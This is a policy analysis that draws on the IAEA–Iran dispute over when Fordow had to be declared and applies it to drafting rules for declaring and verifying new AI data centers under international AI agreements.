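The United States bombed the plant on 22 June, during twelve days of attacks on Iran that Israel had begun on 13 June. Grossi concluded from satellite images that Fordow had probably suffered "very significant damage". The Agency withdrew its inspectors from the country by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it.

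What remains inside the mountain is still unclear. Iranian officials have said that, because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, Iran no longer enriches uranium, and Reuters describes both sites as destroyed or badly damaged. In February 2026 the Agency saw activity at Fordow in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. New American and Israeli attacks began that month, and in its June report the Agency recorded damage at Natanz and at a heavy water plant but no new damage at Fordow. Iran has not reported on the plant's condition or let anyone in to check it.

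### Whether the old UN resolutions are back in force

Resolution 2231 let a member of the 2015 deal bring back the Council's earlier resolutions by complaining that another member was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The earlier resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them ended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started this procedure, known as snapback, on 28 August 2025.

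The Board and the Agency treat the old Security Council resolutions as having been back in force since 28 September 2025. If they are, the Council again requires Iran to apply the modified Code 3.1 and to suspend enrichment.

Iran calls measures based on snapback "null and void". Russia and China also reject snapback, arguing that the three European governments had not followed the deal's dispute procedure or met their own commitments under the deal. The Europeans reply that Iran had been breaking the deal's limits for years.

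The disagreement reached the Board in November 2025, when it passed a resolution noting that the old orders applied again and urging Iran to comply fully with its Safeguards Agreement. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the vote was 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, and that China, Niger and Russia voted against. Russia and China had supported the Board's 2009 resolution on Fordow.

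Iran responded by ending the Cairo agreement, which Grossi and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi had signed on 9 September to set out how inspections would resume. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the Agency, told the Board that the American and Israeli attacks had caused the present situation (Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*).

Snapback matters less for Code 3.1 than for enrichment. If the Agency is right about Article 39, Iran has to declare new plants early whether or not the old resolutions have returned. The Safeguards Agreement does not forbid enrichment, so the order to stop enriching applies only if the resolutions have returned. Iran declared the Isfahan plant more than three months before they could have returned, so its letter cannot have breached the 2010 order, but its refusal since then to provide the design could be a breach.

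### The memorandum of June 2026 and the November Board meeting

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after Grossi attended indirect talks between American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war and negotiate a final deal within 60 days.

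The memorandum does not mention Code 3.1, the declaration of new facilities or the return of inspectors to the bombed sites. The full text is in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). The memorandum gives the Agency only one task, supervising the dilution of Iran's enriched uranium under a plan the two governments had not yet agreed on. Iran also promised to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear program, but nobody could establish what that was without inspections. The text also leaves open whether Iran could finish a plant it had already started, such as the one at Isfahan.

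The United States also committed to ending the Security Council and Board resolutions on Iran as part of a final deal. Ending them would have removed, for a second time, the order to apply the early-declaration rule. Unless the negotiators had written the rule into the new deal, the Agency would again have had only Iran's 2003 letter and Article 39 to rely on.

Iran may also have addressed inspections outside the memorandum's text. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, reportedly mentioned a side letter in which Iran invited the Agency to inspect its nuclear sites and find its enriched uranium, according to FDD's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). Iran's public statements do not fit this. Within a week of the signing, it announced that inspectors would not be able to visit key sites bombed in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't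 allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). On 24 June Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi wrote that there was "no plan for access" and that a final agreement would settle the matter. Grossi told reporters the same day that inspections would take place, according to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

Fighting resumed about two weeks after the memorandum was announced. Negotiators met in Switzerland and Qatar to discuss how to carry it out, but talks on the final deal never opened, and neither government announced an extension before the 60 days ran out on 17 August, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026). In November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal. Araghchi had already said that Iran saw no need to meet the Americans "at this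 stage".

The Board met in the third week of November. Grossi reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

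Iran answered that it had no solid guarantee against its enemies using information from inspections to plan further attacks, since the United States sits on the Board. It made a similar argument about Fordow in 2009, when it had only been threatened. The argument is stronger now that the United States and Israel have bombed its declared plants. Even so, it is an argument for protecting what inspectors learn, and Grossi has offered to discuss arrangements that take Iran's security into account. In February he told Iran that it could not make its cooperation conditional on an end to the threats.

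## What the case implies for declaring new AI data centers

Researchers who draft international agreements to limit AI work have to decide when a government must report a new data center. Iran and the Agency never settled a similar question about nuclear facilities. An AI data center, like an enrichment plant, is a large building full of specialized machines that can do either permitted or forbidden work.

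Miles Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written during the attacks of June 2025, compares the nuclear and AI fields but does not discuss Fordow or when Iran should have declared it. Applying the Fordow dispute to data centers is an inference from the nuclear record rather than a finding of the AI literature.

### Why AI agreements would rely on declarations

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialized chips that run for months. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors have to confirm both that a state used its declared chips as it says it did and that it has no undeclared data centers or large collections of chips elsewhere. A list of declared sites helps with both tasks, because inspectors know where to go and an unlisted data center can be a violation whatever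 its chips were doing.

Nuclear safeguards are an obvious model. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists nationwide inventories of dual-use items among the problems nuclear and AI verification plausibly share. It also warns that governments are probably less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI while they treat its risks as a low priority.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work toward superintelligent AI, has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each country to keep every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that the field uses as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000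 in 2025.

The draft treaty gives each country 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, with their locations and the serial numbers of the chips where available. The country must then update the register at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the treaty's technical body has to approve the move. New chips would be monitored from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility.

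All these deadlines depend on chips, and the draft's articles on chips set no date for reporting a building that has none yet. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals, including this one, into categories. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations, but advance notice of construction is not among the categories.

The approach resembles the 180-day rule, with chips in place of nuclear material. It makes some sense, since an empty hall cannot train a model, but it leaves the same gap. The owner of a half-built hall with enough power for 100,000 chips could say the declaration was coming later. Inspectors would also have less time to prepare. Baker and colleagues describe sensors and network taps that could monitor chips from outside, which would presumably be easier to plan for while a site is under construction.

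### The triggers applied to two data centers

Colossus, the first data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how quickly a company can finish one. On Monday 2 September 2024, Musk posted that xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online over the weekend and that the work had taken 122 days (Fortune, 2024). If the cluster came online on Sunday 1 September, work began on 2 May. NVIDIA, which helped to build it, also says it took 122 days, and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived.

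Most large sites take much longer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, is more typical. In *Huawei Horinger*, the research institute Epoch AI dated the site's construction from satellite images and other evidence.

| Possible trigger | Colossus, Memphis | Horinger, Building 1 |
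|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | March 2024 by one account, 154 to 184 days before operation | Unknown, but no later than 8 October 2023 |
| Work starts on the site | 2 May 2024, 122 days before | 8 October 2023, 612 days before |
| Fixed notice of 180 days | 5 March 2024 | 13 December 2024 |
| 14 days before the chips arrive | About 30 July 2024, 33 days before | Unknown |
| Chips arrive | About 13 August 2024, 19 days before | Unknown |
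| Operation | 1 September 2024 | By 11 June 2025 |

The chip dates for Colossus are based on the assumption that training began when the whole cluster came online. If xAI started training on part of it earlier, the first chips arrived earlier too.

The triggers for declaring a facility fall in the same order at Horinger as at Fordow. A 180-day notice would have come 14 months after workers began clearing the land, so a rule requiring declaration upon the decision to build would have given inspectors far more time.

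At Colossus, by contrast, the 180-day notice would have been due 58 days before work began, and possibly before Musk had settled on Memphis. A company cannot report a site it has not chosen, so the rule would have worked as a waiting period. If xAI had given notice on the day work started, it could not have switched the cluster on until 29 October, eight weeks later than it did.

The old nuclear deadline, which was too weak for enrichment plants, could therefore be the stricter one for a data center that takes less than six months to build. A treaty might need to require both notice at the decision to build and a minimum interval between notice and operation. The wait would be expensive for a company racing its competitors, and governments would have to decide whether the extra inspection time was worth it.

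The notice that Scher and colleagues propose would have come about a month before Colossus opened. A month might be enough time to count the chips, but it is very little time to design and install monitoring for 100,000 of them.

### Early triggers are hard to date

Published accounts disagree on when xAI chose Memphis. Fortune wrote that the company selected the site in June 2024. An encyclopedia article, *Colossus (supercomputer)*, cites Forbes in saying that Musk took about a week to decide. It also says that he finalized the decision in March and that construction started right away. Neither version fits Musk's figure of 122 days. Choosing the site in June would have left at most 92 days before 1 September, and starting construction in March would have left at least 154. xAI announced the site in June, which may explain Fortune's date.

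The IAEA had to determine when Iran decided to build Fordow, but Iran had strong reasons to obscure the date, and the agency never established it. Brundage expects a similar problem with AI, because inspectors can check large-scale enrichment more easily than whether a government has decided to build a weapon.

Outsiders can see construction but may still disagree about when it began. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that the project had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter. But an image from 3 May shows two fenced construction yards. Depending on the definition, work began in May, in October or at some point between. A treaty that makes ground-breaking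 the trigger for declaration would have to define the term, for example as the first excavation.

Companies' announcements are not a safe substitute. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures at Ajman were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations. Iran had reason to give a late date for Fordow, whereas a company looking for customers may prefer an early one.

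A permit is useful because it is an official, dated document, but local law decides who needs one and for what. In 2024 xAI could get permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025. For its second Memphis data center, the company put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. A government hiding its own data center can keep the permits secret or do without them.

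The decision to build is still a useful trigger because it covers half-built sites, even if nobody can name the day it was made. But Fordow suggests that the rule should also cover disputes over the date. Negotiators could have it presume that a state has decided to build by the time of the first excavation, chip order or public announcement, unless the state produces records that show otherwise. Under that rule, the satellite images of renewed work at Fordow in 2006 would have put the burden on Iran to hand over the dated drawings it withheld.

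The presumption would sometimes be unfair, because a company may clear land or reserve chips for a project it later drops. A short preliminary notice that the state can withdraw would limit the damage.

### Converted buildings and changes of use

xAI put the main hall of Colossus in a factory that had closed in 2020, so it didn't have to break ground. Iran described Fordow as a conversion too. A rule that refers only to "construction" leaves room to argue over whether conversion counts, so the wording should also cover converting and equipping an existing building.

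A conversion on this scale still leaves traces outside. On 9 July 2024, almost eight weeks before Colossus came online, the Memphis utility published an annotated satellite image that marked an existing 8-megawatt (MW) substation and the site for a new 150 MW one. But a smaller conversion is a good way to hide a data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building is easier than putting it underground or under the sea. Equipment can arrive in normal shipments, and staff can come and go without raising suspicion.

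A rule is harder to write for sites with several possible uses. At Horinger, workers began clearing three zones on the same day. Two of the zones later received the amount of cooling that AI chips need, and the third did not. Images from October 2023 could not have shown which zones would get that cooling, just as early images of the Fordow tunnel did not show its purpose.

One way around this is to make every large data center declarable, whatever its owner says it is for. That seems manageable at a threshold of 10 MW, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, which is probably too low. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. At the 16-chip limit Scher and colleagues propose, there would be many more sites, and requiring early notice of each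 one would mostly add paperwork.

Drafters would also have to say what counts as one site. Huawei's first building at Horinger was running by June 2025, and two more followed in May and August 2026. One report suggests that the campus could grow to 50 buildings. Epoch AI treats buildings with a shared owner or operator as a single data center if they are within about 10 km. That is sensible for a database, but in a treaty it could let a single declaration cover years of expansion. Each new building should therefore have its own declaration deadline.

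A data center's use can also change without any building work. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the AI company Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity of Colossus, which another company owns. An operator can switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to training a new model. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes could take hours or even seconds. Early notice of a building does not reveal these changes, so it can only supplement the monitoring of chips that Baker and colleagues describe.

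### If one party stops following the rule

Iran could claim to return to the 180-day rule because each country agreed on its own deadline with the Agency, and Iran had an older version to go back to.

The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids part of this problem. Its deadlines for registers and chip transfers are in the treaty itself, and changes to its technical definitions would apply to every member, so no member could return to an earlier version on its own. The head of the technical body could change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. A government could still leave the treaty or stop sending its register.

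Withdrawal would be more dangerous under a data center treaty than under the NPT because data centers can be built so quickly. The NPT allows a member to leave on three months' notice, which is about three quarters of the time xAI took to build Colossus. For data centers, the notice period would have to be longer than the fastest known construction time. The treaty could also require a member to report any site it chose while the rule applied, even after it leaves. That would again require establishing when the member chose the site, which is another reason to have a presumption.

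### Notice rules in existing law

A treaty binds governments, but companies build most large data centers. A company's board may choose a site months before any official hears of it. A treaty on data centers would therefore have to cover decisions to build as well as decisions to authorize building, as the modified Code 3.1 does. It would also need domestic laws that require companies to tell their governments in time. Scher and colleagues point to the 1998 American law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private industry.

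Existing AI law offers some wording, though little of it concerns buildings. Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model meets the test for "high-impact capabilities", or after the company learns that it will. The law presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty can begin before training ends, because it depends partly on what the company knows. It applies only to models, so a company could finish a data center of any size without owing this notice.

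A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 comes closer. It would have covered American companies with "the intent to develop within the next six months" a large model or computing cluster, according to Paul Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. An intention, like a decision, comes early, but outsiders cannot easily tell when it was formed. Because the window is only six months, companies would not have had to report vague long-term plans.

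But companies would have reported only once a quarter, and Colossus took just four months to build. A company that decided on a project just after filing one report could be most of the way through construction when it filed the next. The reporting threshold, which Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives as 10^20 operations per second, might also have caused trouble. 100,000 H100s reach 9.89 × 10^19 at 16-bit precision, just under the threshold, but about twice that at 8-bit precision. Unless the rule fixed the precision, xAI could have argued that the first stage of Colossus did not have to be reported.

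### How well outsiders could check the declarations

A large data center is harder to hide than Fordow was, at least once it is running, because it turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW if nobody is trying to conceal them. Their cooling equipment makes them recognizable. A building for 10,000 H100s may cover only 2,000 square meters but need a row of cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have. Smaller sites are harder to identify, because the cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container.

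The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from one image classifier, a program that recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed four smaller ones. That result does not show how many ordinary buildings the program would mistake for data centers in a search of a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists study is more cautious. It describes satellite images as good for following construction at a known site, but says even very large data centers may look too generic to find without already knowing where they are.

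Epoch AI's record is consistent with the more cautious view. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* explains that researchers find candidate sites through company announcements, news reports and databases, and then study the images. By September 2026 they had covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This coverage is impressive for public sources, but it depends on companies being willing to talk. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) warns that some countries deliberately underreport their computing projects, and that the gaps are especially large for China.

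Deliberate concealment makes the search even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding a site at the upper end would be difficult. Power records would help only if the government shared them, and even then a data center could be mistaken for a cryptocurrency mine, which has the same steady demand. A site could also generate its own electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and says military reactors already produce power on that scale. It adds that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other digging.

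Intelligence agencies can do better than public researchers, but they would have less time than they had at Fordow, where they watched a tunnel for at least two years before they were confident of its purpose. A government that converted a building as fast as xAI did could be training a model before analysts agreed on what the building was for.

Chip delivery records may be the best check on a late declaration. Only Iran knew when uranium would reach Fordow, but when a country buys its AI chips abroad, the supplier also knows when they ship. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. A treaty body with access to these companies' delivery records could check each country's declarations against them.

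This check is weaker for chips already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten find that about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data have a known owner, and they expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. Owners can also move chips between buildings, so Scher and colleagues want notice of every transfer. The check is also weaker where the buyer and the supplier are the same company, as at Horinger, which Huawei fills with its own chips.
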